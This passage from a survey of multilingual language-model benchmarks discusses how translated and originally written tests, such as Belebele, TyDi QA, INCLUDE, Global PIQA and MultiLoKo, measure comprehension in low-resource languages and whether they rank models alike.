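The tie in Vietnamese doesn't establish native-level understanding of Vietnamese idioms, because none of the Vietnamese items used an idiom literally, and models failed most on literal uses. In the low-resource languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right meaning for 95% of figurative uses but only 53% of literal ones. It seems to have recognised the idiom and given too little weight to the rest of the sentence. Some of the literal answer options also fitted their sentences badly, which may have lowered the models' scores.

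Choosing a meaning is also much easier than using the language. When GPT-5 drafted dialogues for the test, annotators found its Yoruba and Minangkabau almost unusable and rewrote nearly all of the text in both languages.

*Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tests Irish grammar. Fluent speakers wrote 1,020 pairs of phrases or sentences, one correct and one with a single error. For example, "ar an lampa" ("on the lamp") is correct, and "ar an nlampa" is not. Three native speakers judged every pair and averaged 90.1%, while GPT-5, with its reasoning turned down or off, scored 73.5%. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 80% and 47%.

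The three speakers agreed on only 77% of the pairs. The test follows the official standard for Irish, and a speaker of a regional dialect may reasonably accept a form that the standard rejects. "Native level" therefore depends on which native speakers take the test. Grammar is also an imperfect measure of reading, since a reader who missed the extra "n" in "nlampa" would still know where the object was.

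Many studies compare a model's performance in other languages with its own performance in English. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* gave five models the same questions about professionally translated articles and changed only the language of the article. On the harder questions, scores were about 17% lower in the 16 target languages than in English. But most of that gap also appeared in Portuguese, a high-resource language. One reason may be the scoring, which counted words shared with an English reference answer. A model reading the English article could copy those words, while one reading the Portuguese article had to come up with them itself.

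Raters who didn't know the source language preferred answers from higher-resource languages in 61.6% of comparisons, excluding ties. This suggests that some of the loss is real, although the raters agreed poorly when they scored answers one at a time. Surprisingly, the gap was largest for questions that asked for stated facts or for information combined from different parts of the text, and smaller for those that required the most interpretation. These results don't show how far the models are from a native reader, because their English answers were also far from perfect.

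### Round trips through several languages

A study from April 2026 tests whether a model can carry meaning into other languages and back. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, work as follows:

1. They take an English text, such as an academic abstract or an informal message.
2. The model translates it into another language, then translates that version into a third language, and so on through a chain of four.
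3. The model translates the last version back into English.
4. A second model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the two English texts. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content.
5. A text passes if its quality score is at least 80.

The full benchmark sends 200 texts through eight chains. It needs no reference translations, and the judge only has to compare English with English.

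To check whether the method measures something users care about, Skorobogat and colleagues compared it with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Here they used simpler round trips, from English into one language and back, in Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They ranked three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, which made six variants. The rank correlations with users' ratings were:

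| Test | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 |
| Translated competition mathematics (MT-AIME24) | −0.09 |
| Local exam questions (INCLUDE) | −0.26 |

For six items without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / 210

where *d* is the difference between a variant's two ranks. A value of 0.94 means that two neighbours swapped places and the other four matched exactly. Only six of the 720 possible orderings fit at least this well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The two negative values are too close to zero, with only six variants, to show that higher scores on those tests go with lower ratings. The variants also come in pairs. Extended reasoning raised mathematics scores by more than 20 points without making users any happier, and this contrast probably accounts for much of the low correlation.

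The error analysis supports the same conclusion. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted the mistakes that one model, Qwen3-235B, made in 11 languages. On the mathematics test, most were errors of logic or calculation, as were all of those in French, Russian and Thai. On INCLUDE, most came from gaps in factual knowledge, as did over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese. The model had usually understood the question, so better scores on these tests could come from better mathematics or more facts. The criticism applies less to Belebele, which the study didn't include, because its questions require little mathematics or factual knowledge.

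The most striking result concerns low-resource languages. The best open models scored above 88 quality points on chains of high-resource languages and below 50 on the low-resource ones. The pass rates, as percentages, show where they failed:

| Model | High-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
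| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |

The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. A serious mistake in Quechua carries through to the end of the chain, so a 4% pass rate doesn't mean that Gemma fails equally in all four languages. Testing each language separately would show where the meaning is lost. There is also no evidence that these low-resource results match users' opinions, because all seven languages in the comparison with LMArena have plenty of digital text.

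Round trips also test writing more than reading. A model might understand a Guarani newspaper fairly well and still write poor Guarani, so its pass rate would understate its comprehension. The opposite error is also possible, because a stiff, word-for-word Quechua sentence may translate neatly back into English, and the judge never sees the Quechua. Skorobogat and colleagues found that strong models often preserved awkward wording instead of repairing it, which makes some errors easier to detect. But only a Quechua speaker could judge whether the Quechua was natural.

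The method tests some of the abilities that Belebele leaves out. Averaged over all models and chains, 61.5% of texts about basic meaning passed, compared with 30.8% of informal texts, which contain slang and shifts of register. In a separate set of difficult cases, idioms and cultural metaphors had the lowest pass rate, at 35.3%.

### Native speakers as judges

Some projects ask native speakers to rate a model's answers directly. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes one, Samiksha, which covers health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Five Indian health organisations explained what people ask them about, and fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions from their own experience. One Kannada question came from someone with dengue who had heard that eating papaya leaves would help.

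Twenty-three native speakers and two AI judges, GPT-4o and an Indian model called Sarvam-M, rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The AI judges gave nearly everything top marks. Their ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's. People and AI judges still ranked the three models in much the same order by average score. But when choosing between pairs of answers, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

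Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings, and the raters weren't doctors, so their judgements of accuracy were general impressions. Even so, an AI judge that rates almost every Malayalam answer excellent can't show whether Malayalam speakers would agree. The round-trip study partly avoids this problem because its judge reads only English.

Uppadhyay and colleagues group Samiksha with Pariksha, an earlier project that also drew on the communities concerned, and describe such work as scarce. They also cite Pariksha among the studies in which AI judges often disagreed with people, especially in low-resource languages. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited gave details about their annotators, such as where they came from or how much education they had.

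### Belebele read aloud

Even a good reading test can miss most everyday use of a language that people mainly speak. Many speakers of Xichangana, for example, went to school in Portuguese and may rarely read their own language. Their scores on a written test could understate how well they understand the language.

In *2M-BELEBELE*, Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a spoken version of Belebele in 74 languages. They matched its passages with existing recordings of FLORES sentences and had native speakers record the missing sentences, the questions and the answer options. In their experiments, speech-recognition software transcribed the passages, and Llama 3 answered written questions about the transcripts.

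The reported accuracy was about 2 to 3 points lower for speech than for text, but the gap depends on the speech recognition software. Across 39 languages, Llama 3's chat version scored 87.0% on the written passages, 84.8% on transcripts from Meta's SeamlessM4T and 79.1% on transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper. With Whisper, the number of languages above 70% fell from 37 to 30. Accuracy in English fell by almost nothing with either system, while Burmese, Maltese, Shona and Yoruba had some of the largest drops. Both systems supported all 39 languages, so the average leaves out those with the weakest speech technology.

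The recordings in spoken Belebele are much easier to follow than ordinary speech. Costa-jussà and colleagues asked for native speakers who knew the conventions for reading aloud, and had them read translated news and travel advice. In a conversation at a market, people interrupt one another, leave sentences unfinished and switch languages. A system could do well on spoken Belebele and understand little of such a conversation.

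Costa-jussà and colleagues also recorded a version in American Sign Language. The one openly available model they tried scored no better than chance.

### Narrow tests and narrow claims

Belebele leaves out humour and conversation, which is reasonable because no single test could cover everything a native speaker does. Its narrow scope and short passages also make failures easier to explain. Many uses of language models don't require native-level understanding, such as finding the opening hours in a Zulu clinic notice.

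Belebele can be defended as long as the claims based on its scores are narrow. An 80% score in Zulu means that a model correctly answered 80% of multiple-choice questions about short, formal passages translated from English, which isn't enough to show that it "understands Zulu" or is "near human".

The defence also assumes that other tests cover what Belebele omits, which is largely true for English. But low-resource languages typically have tests for only one to three types of task, which Uppadhyay and colleagues consider far too few to support claims of general competence. If a language has only Belebele and a translation test, its speakers have no published evidence on whether a model can follow their idioms, jokes or phone calls.

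## How tests are written from original material

Filling those gaps takes original material, meaning text first written in the language being tested. A test can be only partly original. AfriQA, for example, pairs questions in African languages with passages in English and French. Many original tests have no passage, so a model has to know the answer as well as understand the question.

### Questions from people who don't know the answer

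*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) collected about 204,000 questions in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu. Annotators saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question they were curious about. Someone who read "Apple is a fruit", for example, might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. A Google search then found an article in that language's Wikipedia, and annotators marked the answer in it, if there was one.

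As in AfriQA, the people who wrote TyDi QA's questions hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't copy their wording. In a simplified version of TyDi QA, the average Russian question shares 0.16 words with the text around the answer, compared with 1.13 in XQuAD, the translated test. Simple word matching is therefore much less useful in TyDi QA. Its subjects are also less tied to English. One Bengali question is about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English texts seldom mention.

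The method works badly for languages with a small Wikipedia. Annotators found a short answer to 69% of the Arabic questions but only 22% of the Swahili ones. The simplified version of the test drops the unanswerable questions and gives the model only the paragraph that contains the answer.

*TyDi QA-WANA* (Riley, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa, but had models read whole articles. It also changed the scoring to give models full marks for correctly replying that an article has no answer. About 83% of the Tajik questions and 70% of the Algerian Arabic ones have no answer in their article. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 74 in Tajik and 48 in Algerian Arabic. A program that always replied "no answer" would score about 83 and 70, if the questions used for the published results are typical.

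Tajik was one of Gemini's best languages on this test and Farsi was its worst, at 42, although Farsi has far more text online. Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring, because more than half of the Farsi questions are answerable.

### School and licensing exams

Exam boards have already written reading tests in many languages. For *NaijaRC*, Aremu, Alabi and colleagues (2023) took comprehension passages and questions from West African school-leaving exams in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. They could find past exams only in print, so they digitized them with text-recognition software and corrected the many misread accents by hand.

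One Yoruba passage is about a lawyer, Ìsọ̀lá, who is a native of Béyìíòṣe, and his father, Bádéjọ, who grows cocoa. Readers must name Bádéjọ's native town, but the passage gives only his son's, so they have to assume the two are the same. Yoruba speakers usually trace their hometown through their father, so this is an easy assumption for them, but the text alone doesn't confirm it.

The test is small, with 88 questions each in Hausa and Igbo and 171 in Yoruba. GPT-4 Turbo scored 48.9% in Hausa and 40.9% in Igbo, but the margin of error on that 8-point gap is nearly 15 points. Aremu and colleagues also removed questions about the meaning of underlined or italic words because most language models couldn't handle them. These questions directly tested vocabulary. Plain text loses the underlining, but the questions could have quoted the word instead.

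Most exams test knowledge. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school, university, professional and driving exams in 52 countries. Nearly 40% came from datasets other researchers had already published. Few of the questions come with a passage. Someone taking a Greek driving test has to know Greek traffic law as well as Greek, and a wrong answer doesn't show which they lacked.

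INCLUDE labels about a third of its questions, in subjects such as mathematics and physics, as independent of region, to separate general knowledge from local knowledge. The researchers labelled whole exams because labelling each question would have cost too much, so a sum in an accounting exam would get the same label as a question about local tax law in the same exam.

Exams have an advantage over most other sources because thousands of people have already taken them. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) uses 750 questions on 156 texts from Norwegian school reading tests, along with the answers of 2,359 students, so testers could compare a model with those students on the same questions. But exams can't supply questions in languages that schools don't examine, which may include Xichangana.

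### Swahili stories and Kyrgyz news

Researchers can also collect texts in a language and have native speakers write questions about them. *KenSwQuAD* (Wanjawa, Wanzare and colleagues, 2022) uses 1,445 Swahili stories, articles and essays, many from school writing competitions. They are 100 to 2,000 words long, so even the shortest is longer than the average Belebele passage. Six Swahili teachers wrote at least five questions for each text, including one that asked how or why.

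The guidelines recommended no more than three words for most answers. The researchers left out poems, plays, dialogue and texts in mixed languages because these were harder to annotate. When a second annotator answered 900 of the questions, only 54% of the answers matched the first annotator's word for word. Most of the mismatched pairs meant the same thing, such as "mama yake" and "mamake", which both mean "his or her mother". Scoring by exact wording would therefore mark many fluent readers' correct answers as wrong.

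Some questions also have several right answers. One text about farming says that animals provide meat and that chickens provide eggs. The only accepted answer to the question "What do animals provide?" is "fertilizer", so a model that replied "eggs" would be marked wrong.

*KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading test for Kyrgyz, which has about four million speakers in Kyrgyzstan. Nineteen students wrote 400 multiple-choice questions on passages from Wikipedia, news, literature and school mathematics, and four supervisors and a professional linguist checked the questions. The Kyrgyz is original, but the passages have only two to five sentences, so the test shares Belebele's main weakness. For example, one question asks in which century a medieval Kyrgyz state was at its height, which the first sentence of the passage states.

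The same benchmark includes Kyrgyz school exam questions without passages, so it can be used to compare reading with knowledge. On samples of 100 questions per subject, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered 93% of questions about literary passages it was given, but only 49% of the exam questions about Kyrgyz literature. The high reading score makes it more likely that the low exam score came from limited knowledge of Kyrgyz books than from poor Kyrgyz.

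### New questions from local experts

For *Global PIQA*, speakers wrote questions about everyday life, with two possible answers each. Contributing researchers received co-authorship instead of pay. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted their questions without help from a language model. One group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural.

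The official set of *Global PIQA* contains 100 locally written questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of them involve local food, customs or other features specific to a culture. With so few questions per variety, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. *Global PIQA* warns that the questions reflect the people who wrote them and may not represent a whole culture.

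OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a more specialised test of Indian culture, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The 261 experts who wrote the questions include a Telugu screenwriter, a Malayalam poet and a chess grandmaster. For each question, an expert listed what a good answer should contain and how many points each element was worth. A language model then checks answers against the list.

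For IndQA, OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This leaves room for improvement, but it also means that low scores are partly a result of the selection. A model could handle most ordinary questions about Indian food or law and still do badly on IndQA. OpenAI acknowledges that the selection could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors.

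*MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) filtered its questions similarly, keeping those that at least three of five leading models got wrong. Native speakers wrote 1,055 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese, on grammar, wordplay, traditions and culturally specific mathematics. The best model, o3-pro, scored 49%. None of the three languages is low-resource, so the test is mainly useful here as a template for other tests.

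### A trip to Cancún

In one of MultiNRC's Spanish questions, someone planning a trip to Cancún in 2026 asks which dates to fly so that they are there for the Día de la Candelaria and have two full weekends at the beach. The accepted answer is to leave on Friday 30 January and return on Monday 9 February.

The Spanish is simple. The hard part is knowing that Candelaria falls on 2 February, working out that this is a Monday in 2026, and counting the weekends. A model could understand every word and still fail because it had the holiday's date wrong. If another model knew the date and answered correctly, its higher score would make it look better at Spanish, when the difference was knowing one fact about Mexico.

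A tester could add the date of Candelaria to the question. If the first model then answered correctly, its Spanish was already good enough.

The question also has more than one valid answer, a problem unrelated to language or culture. Flying out on Friday 23 January and back on Tuesday 3 February would also cover the holiday and two full weekends, but a judge with only one accepted answer would probably mark that wrong.

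### Questions written by a model

Paying people to write questions in hundreds of languages would be very expensive. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro instead. The model read a Wikipedia article and wrote two to ten questions about it in the same language, with answers copied exactly from the article. It then rephrased each question without seeing the article, to make the questions harder to answer by matching words. This produced 1.2 million questions in 306 languages.

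The coverage was broad, but the quality checks were much less thorough. Volunteers rated the questions in 30 languages, and the average rating in each was at least "mostly natural". But Smart told them to judge only fluency, not whether a question could be answered. Software confirmed that each answer's words appeared in the article, but nobody checked that they answered the question.

In the other 276 languages, a reader has to trust that Gemini wrote sensible questions. This is a particular problem for low-resource languages, because Gemini's command of them is one of the things a test should measure. If Gemini misunderstood an article, its question could be wrong, and a model that read the article correctly would be marked wrong. Questions may also be easiest for models that make the same mistakes as Gemini.

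The figure of 306 can also be misleading because the list includes Gothic, which has had no native speakers for centuries, and invented languages such as Volapük and Ido.

None of these tests that pairs original passages with questions written by people covers more than 11 languages:

| Test | Languages | Questions | What is original | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 11 | 204,000 | Articles and questions | Comprehension |
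| NaijaRC | 3 | 347 in the test set | Passages and questions | Comprehension |
| KenSwQuAD | 1 | 7,526 | Texts and questions | Comprehension |
| KyrgyzRC | 1 | 400 | Passages and questions | Comprehension |
| INCLUDE | 44 | 197,243 | Questions, usually without a passage | Knowledge |
| Global PIQA, local part | 136 varieties | 13,600 | Questions, no passage | Everyday knowledge |
| IndQA | 12 | 2,278 | Questions, no passage | Cultural knowledge and reasoning |
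| MultiNRC | 3 | 1,055 | Questions, no passage | Reasoning, wordplay and cultural knowledge |
| MultiWikiQA | 306 | 1.2 million | Articles; a model wrote the questions | Comprehension |

### The costs of original material

Writing original tests requires skilled people in every language. Wanjawa and colleagues had two months and limited funds, and their six annotators didn't get to 215 of the 1,660 texts they received. Using a language model to write drafts may save less work than it seems to. Two of the *Global PIQA* groups that tried it kept only 15% and 22% of the drafts, and a group working on Tamil found the drafts consistently inadequate.

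Source text can also run out. Smart aimed for 5,000 questions per language but exhausted the available Wikipedia articles in 101 of the 306 languages. Even a large Wikipedia may contain little original writing. A program generated most of the articles in the Cebuano edition, one of the largest, by turning database entries into short texts about species and places. Editors also translate articles from other editions, sometimes with software. Clark and colleagues warned in 2020 that the seven-language test MLQA might include machine-translated Wikipedia text, and the same could happen in any test built on Wikipedia. A developer who takes articles from a small edition without having native speakers read them may include the translationese they wanted to avoid.

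Copyright limits the choice of source material. Newspapers, novels and exam papers usually have owners who may not want copies online for any developer to download. *AmharicStoryQA* (2026), which uses 224 folktales from an Ethiopian story website, restricts its dataset to research use. The Kyrgyz team obtained its exam questions from the education ministry. For *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test with pictures, annotators used their own photographs where possible and openly licensed ones otherwise.

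Differences in difficulty between languages are harder to fix with money. Clark and colleagues estimated human performance on TyDi QA by comparing one annotator's answers with two others'. The estimate was 93.3 in Telugu and 53.3 in Japanese, probably because annotators disagreed more in Japanese about exactly which words to mark. Multilingual BERT scored higher in Bengali (47.7) than in Japanese (30.4), but it was further behind people in Bengali, where they scored 79.1. The gap was 31 points in Bengali and 23 in Japanese. Clark and colleagues advise against comparing scores across languages at all.

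The length of the source texts can have a similar effect. *Y-NQ* (2024) compares reading in English and Yoruba using Wikipedia articles. The Yoruba articles are shorter, which makes the answers easier to find, so a model that read both languages equally well should score higher in Yoruba.

Developers may also have to choose between clear scoring and faithful coverage of a language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) describes a test whose writers had to avoid questions whose right answers vary by region. This makes marking fairer but removes some of the variation that Igbo speakers deal with.

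### Keeping scores comparable

Since identical questions are the main advantage of a translated test, several developers have looked for ways to keep some of that advantage with original material. One is to use local content but have every team follow the same instructions. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, did this for 500 questions in each of 31 languages:

1. They took paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited pages of each language's Wikipedia.
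2. Annotators rated how local each topic was, from a singer unknown outside Sweden to YouTube, and the researchers dropped the most global ones.
3. Native speakers wrote questions with one short answer.
4. A separate group reviewed the questions and fixed or replaced faulty ones.
5. Two more people answered each question, and the researchers discarded any that either found wrong or ambiguous.

This makes the questions similar in form, but can't make them equally hard. The most visited pages in one language may be about famous footballers, while those in another may be about minor politicians. The model also has to answer without seeing the paragraph, so MultiLoKo tests knowledge.

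Translating the questions into English partly avoids this problem because the content stays the same. If a model can answer a question about a Bengali radio station in English but not in Bengali, it has learned the fact and the difficulty is probably with the language. Hupkes and Bogoychev found the opposite more often. GPT-4o scored 3 points higher in the original languages than in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6 points higher.

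Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24 points higher in the original languages, but this is probably due more to the scoring than to better understanding. An answer had to match the expected words exactly, and chat models often ignored the required format, especially in English.

Fabbri and colleagues also had their annotators translate questions into English. Scores on the mathematics questions rose by about 10 points on average, while scores on questions about traditions hardly changed. So for questions like the one about Candelaria, missing knowledge was probably a bigger obstacle than Spanish. But they couldn't translate the questions on grammar and wordplay, which depend most on the language and make up 45% of the test.

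*Afri-MCQA* avoids a separate translation step by having each annotator write the question in both their own language and English. The two versions should then mean the same thing, though an annotator thinking about the English version may choose simpler wording in the other language.

A third approach, borrowed from educational testing, is to include the same "anchor" questions in every language's test alongside the local ones. Researchers can then compare models on the same content and see what changes when the content changes. *Global PIQA* has 103 anchor questions, written in English to be as free of cultural references as possible and translated into 131 language varieties.

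Even simple questions about everyday objects were hard to keep the same across languages. The researchers had to drop one about whether sugar melts or dissolves, because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. They removed two about compass directions from the Ekpeye version because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east or west.

An anchor alone also can't explain why models do better or worse on local questions. In Lingala, models did worse on the local questions than on the anchors. In Isoko, a Nigerian language, the best scores were 60% on the anchors and 96% on the local questions, or 47% and 92% after correction for guessing. Models are unlikely to know more about Isoko customs than about everyday objects, so the local questions were probably easier, or the translated anchors harder to follow.

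## Whether original and translated tests agree about models

Questions written originally in each language take longer to produce than translated ones and make languages harder to compare, so developers need to know whether using them would change any conclusion about a model. Suppose a test translated into Swahili gives three models 80%, 70% and 60%, while a test written in Swahili gives them 60%, 50% and 40%. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so a developer could use either to pick the best one. But the translated test scores every model 20 points higher, so a developer who reported its results would be claiming much more about what the models can do. Swahili speakers might also prefer the third model's answers, in which case neither test would match human judgment.

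### Rankings in five Nordic and Baltic languages

The most thorough comparison of rankings is *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), which tested 29 models on DeepL's translations of MMLU, an academic knowledge test, and on six tests originally written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. One of the six, INCLUDE, has both an Estonian and a Lithuanian part, so there are seven pairings of an original test with a translated one.

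The original tests vary widely in content. Skolprov combines Sweden's university entrance exam with licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. Exam-ET contains Estonian school exams, and NRK-Quiz contains quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. DanishCitizenTest uses the exams for Danish citizenship and residence. SwedishFacts covers Swedish people and events, and is the only one without answer options.

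The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the tests agree on about 384 pairs, and 0.51 means about 307.

| Original test | Language | Tau with translated MMLU | Shared models in top five | Shared models in top three |
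|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

Most of these values are high, but they make the translated test look better than it is. The models had between 0.4 billion and 123 billion parameters, and 315 of the 406 pairs compared models from different size groups, where the larger model would usually score higher on any test. If all the disagreements between Skolprov and translated MMLU were within size groups, the tests would disagree on about a quarter of the remaining 91 pairs. The two tests also had the same top five models, but only one model was in the top three on both. A translated test can therefore separate strong models from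 weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of two strong models is better.

Local content did not always reduce agreement. About 95% of the Danish citizenship questions require local or cultural knowledge, yet the tau was 0.82. SwedishFacts had the lowest agreement, but the reason may be its format rather than its subject, since models write their own answers on SwedishFacts and choose from options on MMLU. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

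### What the translated score adds

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two tests may rank models alike without measuring the same thing. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether translated MMLU helps to predict a model's score on the original test for someone who already knows the model's size and its skill in the language. They used Belebele scores to measure that skill, and fitted two formulas to the 29 models:

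original score ≈ *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × Belebele

original score ≈ *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × Belebele + *d* × translated MMLU

R² is the share of the differences between models' scores that a formula accounts for. It is 1 if the formula predicts every score exactly, and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average for every model. ΔR² is the increase in R² from the first formula to the second, which adds the translated score.

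| Original test | R² without translated MMLU | R² with it | ΔR² | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.128 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.965 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.009 | Marginal |
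| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.035 | Null |

Adding any variable raises R² a little by chance, so the size of the increase alone doesn't show whether an effect is real. Thellmann and colleagues called an effect robust if it was statistically significant and held up both when they randomly resampled the models and when they removed each of the 17 model families in turn. The Danish effect lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen family, and the Estonian INCLUDE effect lost it without Qwen. For SwedishFacts, the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.242).

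A small ΔR² can also mean that little was left to explain. Model size and Belebele scores already accounted for 95.4% of the differences on Exam-ET, and translated MMLU accounted for about half of the rest. On SwedishFacts, the same two measures left almost two thirds of the differences unexplained, and translated MMLU accounted for only about 5% of that remainder.

The analysis depends on Belebele being a good measure of how well a model knows Swedish or Estonian, which is doubtful. Its passages are short and translated, and the strongest models probably all score near the top in Swedish. If Belebele misses real differences in their Swedish, translated MMLU may look informative because it picks up those differences. The four robust effects would still show that the translated score helps prediction, but not that it does so by measuring the same knowledge as the original test.

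The error could also go the other way, because Belebele and translated MMLU were both translated from English. A model that handles translated text well may score higher on both, and controlling for Belebele would then remove part of what makes translated MMLU predictive. This doesn't affect the tau values, which don't involve Belebele.

As a check, the researchers added each model's English MMLU score to both formulas. Translated MMLU still made a significant difference for six of the seven pairings, so general academic knowledge is not the whole explanation. However, this check doesn't fix the measure of language skill, because a model's English score is weak evidence of how well it knows Estonian.

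### When the ranking changes

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that the ranking of models depended on the choice of translated questions. Annotators judged that 28% of 2,850 English MMLU questions required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. The researchers then ranked 14 models in 42 languages, first on these "culturally sensitive" questions and then on the remaining "culturally agnostic" ones. They compared both rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions.

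On average, 5.7 of the 14 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the culturally agnostic ones. Most moved by only one place. Some of the difference came from the sizes of the two sets. The agnostic questions made up 72% of the full set, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one, while a ranking from the smaller sensitive set would vary more.

The two sets also differed in subject. Humanities made up 56% of the sensitive questions but only 10% of the agnostic ones, so a model better at history than physics would rank higher on the sensitive questions regardless of culture. Thellmann and colleagues used equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions from translated MMLU and found nearly matching rankings (tau of 0.91 to 0.94).

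Of the "culturally sensitive" questions that annotators tied to a particular culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, mostly that of the United States. A good score on these questions in Hausa therefore shows that a model knows about America. Singh and colleagues make a strong case that translated MMLU reflects a narrow view of the world, but they had no test originally written in Hausa, so they could not check whether one would rank the models differently.

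Rankings seem most likely to change when some models have a special connection to one of the tests. In the Chinese audit by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini led on the translated questions, and Qwen-Max, a Chinese model, led on the original ones.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a less obvious case in Greek, where the ranking of two models depended on how the questions were translated. On 250 mathematics questions translated by people, a base model scored 95.6% and a version with extra training in reasoning scored 93.6%. On machine-translated questions, the base model scored 90.7% and the trained version 95.3%. Harder questions can't easily explain the reversal, because all three trained versions in the study did better on the machine-translated set.

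The likely cause is that the machine translations came from the same family of commercial models that had written the training examples. Training had exposed the trained versions, but not the base model, to that family's style of Greek. Searching the training data for test questions would not have revealed this advantage, because the data shared the test's style but not its questions.

Even if two tests rank models in the same order, one may separate them more clearly. In *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models on local exams in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese and on translated MMLU. The models' scores were about 9% more spread out on the local exams, though not in Indonesian. The researchers took this as evidence that local exams distinguish models better, but they had no independent measure of ability in these languages to check whether the wider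 spread reflected real differences.

### The same ranking at a different level

MultiLoKo allows a direct comparison of score levels because it includes both local questions collected in each language and human translations of the 500 English ones into the other 30 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that the 11 models ranked in the same order on both sets, and that each model's average scores across the languages differed by at most about 3 points.

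The averages hide large differences in individual languages. GPT-4o's scores on the translated and local questions differed by up to 22 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by up to 21. These results use 250 questions of each kind per language, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points.

The paper defines the sign of these gaps in two contradictory ways, but only one fits its finding that the ranking stayed the same. Under that definition, translated questions overstated GPT-4o's score on local questions by 22 points in one language and understated it by 14 in another. These errors largely cancelled out in the average, so the average doesn't show how inaccurate translated questions can be for a single language.

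Differences in question difficulty probably explain some of the gap, but a developer who used translated tests to decide which languages need work would still often choose different languages than one who used original tests.

The method of translation can also change how high models score. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced the human translations with Google's, every model's average fell by 0.4 to 5.8 points, while the ranking barely changed. Bad translations can also make questions easier. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) points out that grammatical gender can give away an answer. If a question asks whether a man or a woman "was tired", the ending of the Ukrainian word for "tired" reveals which.

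### The case for machine translation

If translated tests are good enough, machine translation could provide them in far more languages than people can. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, a paper at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They used NLLB to translate four tests into 198 languages. The tests included XNLI and one in which models choose the likelier ending to a short story.

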